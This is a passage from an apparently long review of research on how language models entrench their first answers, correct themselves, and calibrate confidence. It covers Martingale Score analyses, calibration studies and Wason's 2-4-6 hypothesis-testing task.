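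These training traces all ended in the right answer, and many may have contained no correction for a model to imitate. Kang and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment on about 6,000 problems. For each problem, they had one trace that moved from a wrong candidate answer to the right one and another in which every candidate was right. They built five training sets, in which corrective traces made up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the total.

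The models did not correct wrong answers more often when given more corrective examples. The chance that a right candidate followed a wrong one stayed between 5.0% and 5.9% for the Llama model and between 3.6% and 4.6% for the Qwen model, with no upward trend. These rates are for a single step from one candidate to the next, so a trace with several candidates can move from a wrong candidate to a right one at several points.

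Kang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared two models before and after reinforcement learning. First answers became 7.7 points more accurate in the 7-billion-parameter model and 4.6 points more accurate in the 32-billion-parameter model, while the contribution of reflections grew by 0.1 and 0.3 points, respectively. Both forms of training thus made the models' first answers more likely to be right without making the models noticeably better at correcting wrong ones.

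### Wrong answers that survive full reasoning

A direct reply has no written reasoning behind it, so it ought to be easier to overturn than the first candidate answer in a mathematics trace, which may come after thousands of tokens of work. In *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, Shen and Yao (2026) asked two Qwen models for direct replies and then had them answer the same questions with full reasoning. They counted how often the final answer repeated a wrong direct reply.

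The experiments used MMLU-Pro, a harder relative of the MMLU knowledge test, and two benchmarks built on written scenarios. A MuSR question might require the model to decide how best to assign people to tasks, given a story about them. DetectBench questions require it to piece together clues that a text only implies.

| Model | Benchmark | Direct reply wrong | Share of these with the same wrong answer after reasoning |
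|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | MMLU-Pro | 52% | 26% |
| Qwen3-8B | DetectBench | 44% | 36% |
| Qwen3-8B | MuSR | 42% | 62% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | MMLU-Pro | 41% | 32% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | DetectBench | 39% | 35% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | MuSR | 38% | 59% |

Reasoning changed most of the wrong first answers on MMLU-Pro and DetectBench but fewer than half on MuSR, where Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose only from 58% to 60%. The benchmarks are not fully comparable, because MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options and MuSR questions have far fewer, so two unrelated mistakes are more likely to coincide on MuSR. Even with three options, though, a random guess would match a particular wrong answer only a third of the time.

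A model's direct answer can match its answer after reasoning even if the direct answer did not influence the reasoning. Shen and Yao asked for the direct answer separately, so the model was not reasoning from an answer it had already written. It could have misread the story the same way both times and made the same mistake. Their other results support this explanation. They sampled 20 traces per question, and when the most common answer was wrong, the wrong traces tended to agree on one wrong answer instead of spreading over the alternatives. Sampling traces in parallel prevents one trace's first answer from influencing the others, but the traces can still share a mistake.

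Qwen3-8B does not always favour its earlier answer, either. Shen and Yao took cases where a confident answer from partway through the model's reasoning differed from its final one, and had the model choose between the two without labels. It picked the final answer in 98% of cases on MuSR and 95% on MMLU-Pro. When only the earlier answer was right, it picked that answer in 0% and 7% of cases. Other models that compared the two full traces also preferred the final answer more than 90% of the time, but only 70% and 62% of the time when they saw summaries of similar length. They seem to have preferred the final answer at least partly because it had more reasoning behind it. The samples were small, with 43 disagreements on MuSR and 61 on MMLU-Pro.

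Wrong answers that have lasted longer tend to be corrected less often. *A Full-Ledger Counterfactual Audit of Adaptive Reasoning* (2026) compared a model's current answer with up to four recent ones from the same trace, then let the model write another 256 tokens. When a wrong answer matched all the recent ones, a Qwen3 model recovered in 10% of continuations and a DeepSeek model in 5%. When it matched fewer than half of them, the recovery rates were 31% and 28%. Stability may make an answer harder to change, or hard questions may produce mistakes that are both stable and difficult to fix.

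Seeing a competing answer may be enough to make a model abandon a wrong one. In conversations with smaller chat models, *Not One Belief* (2026) found that asking the same question again corrected almost no wrong answers. Stating the right answer in the second message corrected many, whether or not the message also said the first answer was wrong. Stating a plausible wrong answer turned many right answers wrong. Saying only "I think that's wrong" made answers unstable without moving them in any particular direction. A model that switches this readily to whichever answer a user supplies is not weighing evidence well, but the result suggests that checking its own answer achieves so little because the model has nothing to switch to if its trace never produces a competing answer.

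In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) studied a more open task than mathematics or multiple-choice questions, which have a single right answer. They asked eight models to invent trick questions like the bat-and-ball problem, without copying existing test items. In that problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The tempting answer for the ball's price is 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents. Other language models judged the questions, and each model then wrote a critique of its failed ones and tried again.

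The share of valid items rose from 23% to 44%. A plain instruction to replace the failed items worked about as well as two of the three forms of self-critique, so much of the improvement may have come from having a second attempt. But among 567 retries that failed, 85% repeated the same type of fault, compared with the 75% expected if faults were drawn at random from the usual mix. That excess is modest, and the judges agreed only moderately with human reviewers, so this is weaker evidence than the results in mathematics.

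### How the strength of a belief affects reasoning

None of these experiments examines what a model writes in favour of its first answer or against the alternatives. Wan and colleagues did, using three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and no special training in long reasoning. They treated writing the reasoning and answering from it as separate stages:

P(R, A | Q) = P(R | Q) × P(A | Q, R)

Here Q is the question, R the reasoning and A the answer.

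They measured how strongly a model favoured its direct reply by the entropy of its probabilities over the n options:

entropy = −(1 / log n) × Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

The result is 0 when one option has all the probability and 1 when the options are equally likely. With five options, a model that gives 96% to one and 1% to each of the others scores about 0.14. Low entropy means a strong belief, whether or not the belief is right.

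The main analysis covers Mistral-7B on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. When the model's belief was strong, its reasoning was shorter, focused more on explaining the answer it supported, and gave fewer reasons for rejecting the other options. The reasoning was also more likely to support the model's direct reply. Of all the results here, this comes closest to measuring one-sided search.

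On easy questions this may be a sensible way to save effort. It is more worrying when the model is confidently wrong, and in those cases it usually kept its direct answer. To find where the mistakes arose, Wan and colleagues had four stronger language models read the reasoning and vote on which answer it supported. The more strongly a model favoured a wrong answer, the more of its errors came from the reasoning it wrote. The step from reasoning to answer remained comparatively reliable, in that the model mostly gave the answer its reasoning supported.

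To study the second stage separately, Wan and colleagues gave one model reasoning that another had written. They chose cases where the reasoning was sufficient to justify a different answer from the one the receiving model gave directly. The receiving model adopted that different answer in 57% to 83% of cases when its beliefs were weak, but in only 38% to 51% when they were strong, depending on the model and benchmark.

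That difference is in the direction Bayes' rule requires, since a stronger belief should take more evidence to overturn. The reasoning also came from another small model and could be wrong. So the experiment shows that a model's belief affects how it uses an argument, but not that the effect is too large. To show that, researchers would need to know how often confident readers were right and how strong each argument was.

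### When the first guess and the reasoning clash

A first guess can also have the opposite effect and lead the model to check more. In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) give an example in which DeepSeek-R1 counts the Rs in "strawberry". The model spelled out the word and found three. It then wrote "But I thought strawberry has two Rs" and recounted repeatedly before answering three.

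To see how common this is, the researchers collected 64 direct replies to each question from three reasoning models and measured the gap between these replies and the model's reasoned answer. The gap was the average difference for numerical answers and the share of replies that did not match for multiple-choice questions. On letter counting, logic puzzles and AIME 2024, traces in the half with larger gaps were 21% to 43% longer than those in the other half.

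Harder questions could produce both bad guesses and long traces. Dang and colleagues checked for this by measuring how much a model wrote before its first answer. Within each task, that amount was almost the same whether the gap was large or small, so the extra length came after the first answer. The check is reasonable, though length is only a rough measure of difficulty.

The researchers also tried to change a model's first guess by fine-tuning it. For 500 letter-counting questions on which a distilled 14-billion-parameter model guessed well, they trained it on statements that gave the wrong counts. Its traces then averaged 455 tokens and its accuracy was 83%, compared with 356 tokens and 90% for a model trained on wrong statements about other words. For 500 questions on which the model guessed badly, training it on the right counts shortened traces from 601 tokens to 412 and raised accuracy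 from 67% to 77%.

This is the best evidence in these studies that a prior belief changes the reasoning, since the questions stayed the same while the belief changed. It does not isolate the effect of the first guess, because fine-tuning stores the false count in the model's weights, where it can affect every step of the trace.

In a separate experiment, Dang and colleagues deleted the question from the model's input once the trace contained an answer. The text after that point shrank by 31% to 54%, while accuracy fell slightly on letter counting and rose on the harder tasks. They argue that looking back at the question brings back the model's initial guess, and found that the model's attention to the question rose sharply when it wrote words such as "wait". But without the question, the model also can't check whether it has answered it, which would shorten the trace too.

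A model that checks its reasoning more when the result contradicts its first guess checks it less when the two agree. This resembles the double standard people apply when they look for flaws only in unwelcome findings. It can still be a good use of effort, as when a chemist repeats a surprising measurement. Suppose a model's first guesses are right on 60 of 100 questions and its reasoned answers on 90, that errors in the two are independent, and that when both are wrong, they give the same answer half the time. The two will agree on 56 questions, where 2 of the reasoned answers are wrong, and disagree on 44, where 8 are wrong. A reasoned answer is therefore about five times as likely to be wrong when it contradicts the first guess.

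The policy depends on the guess being informative. On AIME 2024, DeepSeek-R1's most common direct reply was right on only one of 30 problems, so disagreement with it gave almost no reason to doubt the reasoning. The policy also depends on the guess and the reasoning making different mistakes. If 8 of the 10 wrong reasoned answers in the example matched the guess, the two would agree on 66 questions, with 8 wrong, and disagree on 34, with 2 wrong, so the extra checking would go to the group with the lower error rate.

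Shen and Yao's figures for Qwen3-8B fall between these cases. On MuSR, at least 47% of the reasoned answers that differed from the direct reply were wrong, compared with at most 37% of those that matched it, so a difference was a fair reason to recheck the answer. But 52 of the model's 80 wrong final answers on MuSR, and 48 of its 100 on MMLU-Pro, matched its direct reply. A model that checked carefully only when the two answers differed would therefore check about half or more of its mistakes less carefully.

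## Belief entrenchment and how it is measured

A model can keep its first answer and still become more confident in it, for example by going from 70% at the start of a trace to 95% at the end. Comparing only its answers would miss this change. The model may have found good reasons for the extra confidence, and one trace is rarely enough to tell. Belief entrenchment is a systematic drift, over many questions, towards whatever the model already favoured, which should not happen if its beliefs respond only to evidence.

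### The martingale property

The standard for comparison is the martingale property, which holds that a rational reasoner's expected later belief equals its present belief. It follows from the law of total probability. Let H be a proposition and E a finding that may or may not turn up. If H is true, it is true either with E or without it, so:

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E)

P(H) = P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given not E) × P(not E)

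The left side is the present belief. The right side is the average of the two beliefs the reasoner could end up with, each weighted by its probability.

In the houseplant example, the model's starting belief that the plant got too little water was 75%. Wet soil would occur in 10% of cases if that were right and in 60% if it were wrong. Wet soil therefore has a 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 22.5% chance of being found, and would lower the belief to 33.3%. Dry soil has a 77.5% chance and would raise the belief to 87.1%. The average of these two beliefs, weighted by their chances, is 0.225 × 33.3% + 0.775 × 87.1% = 75%, the same as the starting belief.

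In this example, a rise is more than three times as likely as a fall, but the fall would be much larger, so the expected change is zero. The property is therefore not quite what people often say it is, that a rational reasoner can't predict the direction of its next update.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* illustrates a violation with the witch trials that the confessor Friedrich Spee observed. If an accused woman fled, her accusers took it as proof of guilt, and if she stayed, they said the devil had detained her. If both outcomes raise the probability of guilt, the average of the two resulting probabilities is higher than the starting probability, which the equation rules out.

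*What's BLUF?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to the property, arguing that a forecaster who gives an event a 60% chance should, on average, correctly revise that towards 100% as evidence comes in. This is true of events that go on to happen, but the forecaster doesn't know which events those are. By its own estimate, the evidence will move the forecast towards 100% in six cases out of ten and towards 0% in the other four, for an average of 60%.

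A trace often contains no outside evidence, but a model can still learn by working something out. The martingale property extends to these cases because a model that predicts its calculation will support its guess should already reflect that prediction in its confidence.

### Turning the property into a score

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, proposed a way to test for violations without knowing the right answers. For each question, they take a starting belief b, between 0 and 1, and the change Δb to a later belief. They then fit a straight line through the results for many questions:

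Δb = β₀ + β₁ × b + error

The Martingale Score is the slope β₁, which equals the covariance of Δb and b divided by the variance of b. If the average change is zero at every starting belief, the covariance and the slope are both zero. A positive score means that higher starting beliefs tend to precede larger rises or smaller falls, and a negative score means the opposite.

GPT-4o scored 0.067 on one set of questions. If it initially believed one proposition to degree 0.3 and another to degree 0.8, the expected change in belief would be 0.067 × (0.8 − 0.3), or about 0.034, higher for the second. If the expected change is zero at an initial belief of 0.5, both beliefs move further in the direction they already leaned, on average from 0.3 to about 0.287 and from 0.8 to about 0.820.

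This drift is small, but He and colleagues report scores per reasoning step and point out that the bias can add up over a trace. If the same line applied at each of five steps, the two beliefs would end at about 0.22 and 0.91.

The slope alone does not show where the line crosses zero. With a slope of 0.067 and an intercept of zero, both beliefs would rise, and the belief of 0.3 would move towards the middle. A score of zero does not prove rationality either. A model that became 5 points more confident in every proposition would violate the martingale property, yet its slope would be zero because the shift would appear only in the intercept.

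### Scores for six models

He and colleagues tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick on three kinds of question:

- forecasting questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, two websites where people predict events
- opinions from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post a view and invite others to argue against it
- decisions on whether a machine learning conference should accept a paper, based on its abstract and reviews

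The models either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of themselves. They were given no system prompt, a prompt to consider that they might be wrong, or a "prior-conforming" prompt to argue only for their existing belief. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, then read the reasoning and gave a probability for the proposition after each step.

Scores were positive in 51 of the 54 chain-of-thought settings, and 48 of those 51 were statistically significant. The reported mean was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.103 for r/ChangeMyView and 0.086 for paper review. The paper review mean matches the published scores only if the three negative scores are treated as positive. With their signs kept, the mean is 0.057.

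The prior-conforming prompt is a useful check on the measure because it tells the model to reason one-sidedly, which should raise the score. He and colleagues report mean scores of 0.082 with this prompt, 0.075 with no prompt and 0.072 with the critical-thinking prompt. These differences are no larger than the margins of error. The effect depended on the domain, as shown by the averages below, which are calculated from the published chain-of-thought scores with their signs kept.

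| Domain | No prompt | Critical-thinking prompt | Prior-conforming prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 0.031 | 0.018 | 0.062 |
| r/ChangeMyView | 0.100 | 0.095 | 0.112 |
| Paper review | 0.086 | 0.087 | −0.002 |

Telling the models to argue one side doubled the score in forecasting. It made little difference on r/ChangeMyView, perhaps because the models already argued one side there. With the same instruction in paper review, the average fell to about zero, and all three negative chain-of-thought scores come from this combination.

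One-sided reasoning can produce a negative score. Suppose a model argues for accepting every paper, and the judge ends up at 0.9 each time. A paper that started at 0.3 rises by 0.6 and one that started at 0.8 rises by 0.1, so the slope is −1. The score detects one-sided reasoning only when the side depends on the starting belief.

DeepSeek R1, the only reasoning model of the six, was significantly less prone to entrenchment than the others, though its score was positive in all nine chain-of-thought settings. Because only one reasoning model was tested, the difference could be due to its training or to something else that distinguishes it.

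### Other things that move the slope

Errors in measuring the starting belief push the score down. Suppose a model's belief stays at 0.6 throughout. If the judge first rates it 0.7 and later 0.6, the belief appears to start high and fall, while a first rating of 0.5 with the same later rating makes it appear to start low and rise. Both errors make the slope more negative.

Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, calculated the size of this bias. For a rational reasoner, the measured slope tends towards −σ²/(V + σ²), where σ² is the variance of the errors and V is the variance of the true starting beliefs. If the standard deviation is about 0.05 for the errors and about 0.25 for the true beliefs, the slope is −0.038, which is enough to cancel a real drift about as large as the forecasting average.

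Akke and colleagues confirmed the bias by simulating a perfectly rational agent with noise added to its beliefs, which scored −0.035. They then estimated the slope using the belief from one step earlier, since an error in that rating should be unrelated to errors in the next two. The corrected score was 0.002, with a margin of error that included zero. Claude Opus 4.8 had noticed the problem during a search for bugs, but its proposed fix did not remove all of the bias.

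Noise of this kind can't explain He and colleagues' positive scores, and if anything it makes them too low. But a model whose initial beliefs are underconfident can get a positive score without any one-sided search. Suppose that propositions a model puts at 70% are true 90% of the time, and those it puts at 30% are true 10% of the time. On one question in ten, its reasoning establishes the truth with certainty, and on the rest its belief stays the same. The average belief rises from 0.70 to 0.72 for the likelier propositions and falls from 0.30 to 0.28 for the less likely ones. The slope is 0.04/0.40 = 0.1, about the same as the average on r/ChangeMyView.

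When the truth is known, researchers can distinguish this from entrenchment by splitting the average change into two parts:

average change = (share true − starting belief) + (average final belief − share true)

If a model's average belief in a group of propositions rises from 70% to 80% as it reasons, the Martingale Score is the same whether 70% or 80% of them are true. If 80% are true, the reasoning corrected initial underconfidence. If only 70% are true, the starting belief was accurate and the reasoning made the model overconfident. Initial underconfidence is plausible, since *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work that found larger models to be underconfident on easy tasks and overconfident on hard ones.

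### Whose belief the judge reports

A further difficulty is that the scores describe how a trace would change a reader's belief, not what the model under test believed. He et al. asked GPT-4o, as an independent observer, for its own probability after each step, with an empty first step to record its initial belief. If GPT-4o and the model under test started with different leanings, the recorded initial belief is not the one that shaped the trace.

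GPT-4o also received the whole trace at once, although it was instructed to rate each step using only that step and the earlier ones. If the ending influenced it at all, its early ratings would lean slightly towards the conclusion. Suppose two beliefs really start at 50%, and one ends at 80% and the other at 20%. If GPT-4o rates the starting points at 53% and 47%, the higher rating would seem to predict the rise and the lower one the fall. This error would raise the score.

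The ratings are fairly consistent across judges. GPT-4o's ratings had correlations of 0.75 to 0.78 with those of three other judge models, and of 0.88 (on 20 problems) and 0.72 (on 18 problems) with those of two people. The results therefore probably don't come from a quirk of GPT-4o, but the other judge models followed the same procedure and could share a tendency to let the conclusion affect the early ratings.

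Beliefs inferred from a model's text may also differ from those researchers can read from its activations. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), models played games in which they had to infer something hidden, such as an opponent's strategy. In the early rounds, updates to the beliefs in their activations followed Bayes' rule much more closely than updates to the beliefs they stated. Entrenchment in a trace might therefore partly reflect how the model writes. It would still matter to users, who see the text rather than the activations.

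### The link with accuracy

If high entrenchment scores reflect a fault in the reasoning, they should be associated with worse predictions. He et al. scored predictions with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25.

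The Brier score penalises overconfidence. Suppose 60% of a group of events happen. A forecast of 60% for each has an average Brier score of 0.24. If the model's reasoning raises each forecast to 80%, the average worsens to 0.28. But if 90% of the events happen, raising each forecast from 70% to 90% improves the average from 0.13 to 0.09.

He et al. compared combinations of model, prompt, reasoning method and domain, each with more than 100 questions. Combinations with Martingale Scores further from zero tended to have worse Brier scores. For chain-of-thought forecasting, the fitted line put the Brier score slightly below 0.25 at a Martingale Score of zero and above 0.25 at a score of 0.04. A calibrated forecaster's expected Brier score is never above 0.25, so the predictions in the high-scoring combinations were miscalibrated, and caution at the start can't fully explain the high Martingale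 Scores.

He and colleagues describe the link as causal in domains with known outcomes, but a correlation across settings does not establish that. A model that knows little about world events could both forecast badly and write one-sided traces. Statistical controls for the model, prompt and domain reduce this problem but do not remove it. The prompts provide better evidence because the researchers chose them. Across all settings, reasoning tended to move beliefs slightly closer to the truth, but under the prior-conforming prompt it did not. He and colleagues did not show a link with accuracy in paper review, which they attribute to noise in real acceptance decisions.

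The score is appealing because it doesn't require correct answers, so it can cover subjects such as r/ChangeMyView. He and colleagues suggest that developers could even train models on it. But without correct answers, we can't tell which calibration error produces a positive slope, underconfidence at the start or overconfidence at the end.

### Whether longer reasoning inflates confidence

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Researchers often measure the mismatch with the expected calibration error. They group answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by group size. If a model gets 80 of 100 answers right at 90% confidence and 60 of another 100 right at 60% confidence, the gaps are 0.10 and 0, and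 the error is 0.05.

Rising confidence is a fault only if accuracy does not rise to match it. Researchers disagree about how often confidence rises more than accuracy when models reason for longer, partly because they measure different kinds of confidence.

*The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) studies models that answer questions about images. In one example, the correct answer was 2 inches, but the model's reasoning converged on 3, and the probability it gave to "3" rose sharply as this happened. The researchers argue that the reasoning trace has usually implied an answer before the model states it, so the probability of the final words measures how well they fit the trace rather than how likely they are to be right.

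Reasoning usually raised accuracy in their tests, but it made these probabilities worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Counting how many of ten separate responses to the same question gave the most common answer still worked well as a measure, and often worked better. Longer traces were associated with lower confidence on average, so length itself was not the cause.

*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) measures confidence by asking models to state it. The paper proposes that a model settles on a hypothesis early, that everything it writes afterwards depends on that hypothesis, and that its confidence grows as the text becomes more consistent. This is a reasonable account of how entrenchment could arise, but the evidence for it is thin because the study used 47 trick questions and compared reasoning budgets on only one model, Llama-3.1-8B.

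Their own figures do not fit the claim either. They report that the expected calibration error fell from 0.104 with a budget of about 128 tokens to 0.050 with 512 and 0.015 with 2,048, but also that average confidence exceeded accuracy by more than 0.25 at every budget. The expected calibration error can never be smaller than that gap, so the two sets of figures cannot both be right for the same responses.

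*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) provides stronger evidence of growing overconfidence. Gemini 2.5 Flash had to predict the confidence labels that experts had attached to scientific statements. "Overconfident" here means more confident in a statement than the experts were, which is different from being too sure of one's own answer. On statements from the IPCC, the United Nations' climate panel, the model was 6% overconfident with no reasoning budget and 21.3% overconfident with a budget of 384 tokens. On statements from the IARC, an agency that assesses causes of cancer, overconfidence rose from 15.6% to 35.6% with a budget of 320 tokens.

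*Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reached the opposite conclusion on problems with several solutions. Guan and colleagues asked models to list every valid timetable for a set of courses, or every subset of some numbers that adds up to a target. The models then rated their confidence in the list, and the researchers compared this rating with recall, the share of all valid solutions the model had found.

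With short reasoning on the timetables, the calibration error was above 78% for every model family, because models found few solutions and were confident anyway. Long reasoning lowered the error by at least 18 percentage points, and longer traces were associated with lower confidence. But in two of the three families, the short and long reasoning came from different models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of length. In the third, both came from Qwen3-8B, with its thinking mode off for short reasoning and on for long.

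The most detailed study of stated confidence, *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025), compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts on six sets of questions. The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons. Fewer than 36 of these may be independent, because the published tables give identical figures for two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode. Still, the differences are large. On TriviaQA, switching on Qwen3-32B's thinking mode cut its calibration error from 0.207 to 0.063, while accuracy rose only from 71% to 77%.

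Yoon and colleagues also asked models for an answer and a confidence level before each trace began and after stopping it at ten evenly spaced points. The reasoning models generally became better calibrated as the trace went on, but the non-reasoning models did not. In one trace, the model answered "Cleisthenes" at every point. Its confidence fell when it considered Pericles as an alternative, then rose again once it had rejected him. Confidence should move this way when a model weighs counter-evidence fairly and keeps its answer.

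In another experiment, they used GPT-4.1 to make reasoning traces from a distilled 32-billion-parameter model one-sided, removing the alternatives and backtracking and leaving only the text that supported the final answer. The distilled model then answered again from the edited trace.

| Trace | TriviaQA accuracy | TriviaQA calibration error | NonambigQA accuracy | NonambigQA calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
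| Original | 72.7% | 0.042 | 49.1% | 0.195 |
| Supporting text only | 73.1% | 0.161 | 50.0% | 0.341 |
| No trace | 69.7% | 0.150 | 45.7% | 0.359 |

The one-sided traces gave slightly more accurate answers than the originals, but the model was about as badly calibrated as with no trace. Part of the effect could come from the editing, which also made the traces shorter. But length alone probably doesn't explain it, because making the model reason longer by adding "Wait" did not reliably improve calibration.

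A trace's content therefore seems to matter more than its length. The probability of the final words tends to rise as a trace converges on an answer, whether or not the answer is right. Reasoning that includes alternatives can make stated confidence more accurate, at least on factual questions like these.

### The score on newer reasoning models

Akke and colleagues applied the Martingale Score to five recent models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7. Each model had to find a good combination of components, such as the base, solvent and ligand for a chemical reaction. In each of ten rounds, it chose a batch of experiments and then received the results. Another model, GPT-5-mini, read each reasoning trace and estimated how likely the tested model thought each option was to be in the best combination.

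After correction for noise, the slopes were negative at every round, meaning that the models' beliefs moved too far in response to new results instead of drifting towards their starting point. This held both when the prompts contained full chemical names and when unrelated words replaced the names of the options. The result was the same when beliefs were inferred from the experiments the models chose rather than from the traces.

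A second test, based on Augenblick and Rabin's (2021) *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, gave the same result. The paper showed that a rational reasoner's beliefs move, on average, only as much as its uncertainty falls. For a belief b about a yes-or-no question, movement is the squared change in b, and uncertainty is b × (1 − b). In the houseplant example, checking the soil has an expected movement of 0.050, and uncertainty is also expected to fall by 0.050, from 0.188 to 0.137. The beliefs of Akke and colleagues' models moved more than their uncertainty fell.

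These results are compatible with those of He and colleagues, who measured how beliefs change within a trace, when a model has only its own reasoning to go on. Akke and colleagues compared beliefs between rounds, with new data arriving each time. A model could entrench its beliefs while it reasons and still overreact to new results. The strength of the evidence may also matter. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, and a few noisy experiments in a vast search space are weak evidence.

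An overconfident start can also produce a negative slope, because sound evidence tends to lower beliefs that were too high. An underconfident start has the opposite effect. Akke and colleagues found that the beliefs GPT-5-mini extracted were clearly overconfident, though they could not tell whether the models or the judge caused this. Beliefs also moved about three times as much in the first update as in later ones. Some apparent overreaction may therefore be a reasonable correction of a bad first guess.

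Being ready to change one's mind doesn't guarantee a fair search either. The models mentioned exploration in 92% of their traces, but most of the experiments they chose were close to ones they had already seen.

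## Choosing tests that could prove a hypothesis wrong

Akke and colleagues' models stayed close to familiar experiments. That is a mistake only if other experiments would have been more informative, which depends on which hypotheses are still possible and what result each one predicts. A test is compatible with a hypothesis if the hypothesis predicts that it will pass, and incompatible if the hypothesis predicts that it will fail. Psychologists have argued since 1960 about how a good reasoner should mix compatible and incompatible tests, and researchers now give language models versions of the task that started the argument.

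### Wason's number task

Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule he had in mind. The students tried to discover the rule by writing down other sets of three numbers, with their reasons for choosing them, and Wason told them whether each set fitted. He asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident. The rule was "three numbers in increasing order", which is much broader than the rules that 2, 4, 6 brings to mind.

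Six students announced the right rule first time, 22 announced a wrong one, and one never announced any. The most common wrong rule was that the numbers rise by two. One student tried 8-10-12, 14-16-18, 20-22-24 and 1-3-5, heard that all four fitted, and announced that rule. The correct rule was only that the numbers rise, which is true of every triple that rises by two, so none of these tests could have shown that the guess was too narrow. One of the successful students also started with even numbers, but then tried 2-6-8, 8-54-98 and 1-17-23, each of which lacked another feature that the rule might have required.

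Wason compared each triple with the reasons the student had given so far, and divided the number of incompatible triples by the number of compatible ones. The ratio averaged 1.79 for the six students whose first answer was right and 0.24 for the 22 whose first answer was wrong. Fifteen of the 22 tried no incompatible triples. The students who were wrong also stopped sooner, after an average of 3.7 triples, compared with 8.0 for those who were right.

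More than half the time, students who had heard that their rule was wrong still chose a triple that fitted it. Three announced the same rule again in different words. Eventually 21 of the 29 found the right rule, but Wason told them whenever a rule they announced was wrong, and a scientist doesn't get that help.

### When a compatible test can prove a guess wrong

Wason's result became a standard example of confirmation bias. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, objected that it runs two things together. People do tend to test cases that they expect to pass, a habit Klayman and Ha call the positive test strategy. But such a test can fail, and then it disproves the guess. Whether this can happen depends on how the guess relates to the true rule. Suppose the guess is "rising by two":

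| True rule | How it relates to the guess | Compatible test that disproves the guess | Incompatible test that disproves the guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | Broader | None exists | 2-4-7 passes |
| Consecutive even numbers | Narrower | 1-3-5 fails | None exists |
| Three even numbers | Overlapping | 1-3-5 fails | 4-6-2 passes |

Wason built his task so that the true rule would be broader than the obvious guesses. If the rule were narrower than the guess, someone who tested only examples incompatible with their guess would be just as unable to discover the mistake. Klayman and Ha give the example of a manufacturer who believes that television commercials sell its products, when in fact only prime-time commercials do. Trying magazine advertisements will never expose the mistake, but running more television commercials will.

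A reasoner usually can't know how its guess relates to the truth. But Klayman and Ha show that if it knows how common the thing it wants to predict is, it can still estimate which kind of test is more likely to disprove the guess. Suppose 1% of people have a disease, and a doctor's rule also flags 1% of people, half of them correctly. In a population of 10,000, the rule flags 50 people who have the disease and 50 who don't, and misses another 50 who do. Examining a flagged person will contradict the rule half the time, while examining an unflagged person will contradict it in only 50 of 9,900 cases, or about one in 200.

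If the guess and the true rule each cover a share p of all cases, a compatible test is (1 − p)/p times as likely to disprove the guess as an incompatible one. Compatible tests are therefore more likely to disprove the guess whenever p is below one half, and Klayman and Ha argue that this is true of most things people want to explain. The argument fails for Wason's task because the guess covers far fewer triples than the true rule. The true rule, increasing triples, covers about a sixth of all triples, and the guess, triples that rise by exactly two, covers a tiny fraction of those.

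### The information value of a test

The usual unit for a test's value is the bit, where one bit is what you learn from the toss of a fair coin. If each remaining hypothesis predicts a definite yes or no, the expected information depends only on p, the overall probability of a yes:

information = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Suppose a reasoner gives "rising by two" a probability of 0.7 and "rising" a probability of 0.3, and has ruled out everything else.

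| Triple | "Rising by two" predicts | "Rising" predicts | Probability of a yes | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-10-12 | Yes | Yes | 1 | 0 bits |
| 6-4-2 | No | No | 0 | 0 bits |
| 1-5-9 | No | Yes | 0.3 | 0.88 bits |

The triple 1-5-9 settles the question, but a reasoner would learn nothing from 8-10-12 or 6-4-2, even though 6-4-2 is incompatible with the favoured guess. Wason made the same point about his students' triples, noting that only a triple that fits the true rule but not the guess can eliminate a guess that is too narrow. If the rival were "consecutive even numbers", the triple 1-3-5 would provide 0.88 bits of information despite being compatible with the favoured guess. The number of incompatible tests is therefore only a rough guide to how much a reasoner could expect to learn.

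Overconfidence makes good tests look less valuable. A reasoner that gives "rising by two" a probability of 0.95 would expect only 0.29 bits of information from testing 1-5-9, and one that has thought of no rival hypothesis would expect to learn nothing from any triple. One remedy is to consider several hypotheses at once. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) describes a system in which a language model proposes a varied set of hypotheses and the software picks experiments that discriminate between them. On three simulated science benchmarks, the system recovered the underlying laws and structures more often than earlier methods, with fewer experiments.

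### Language models in Wason's task

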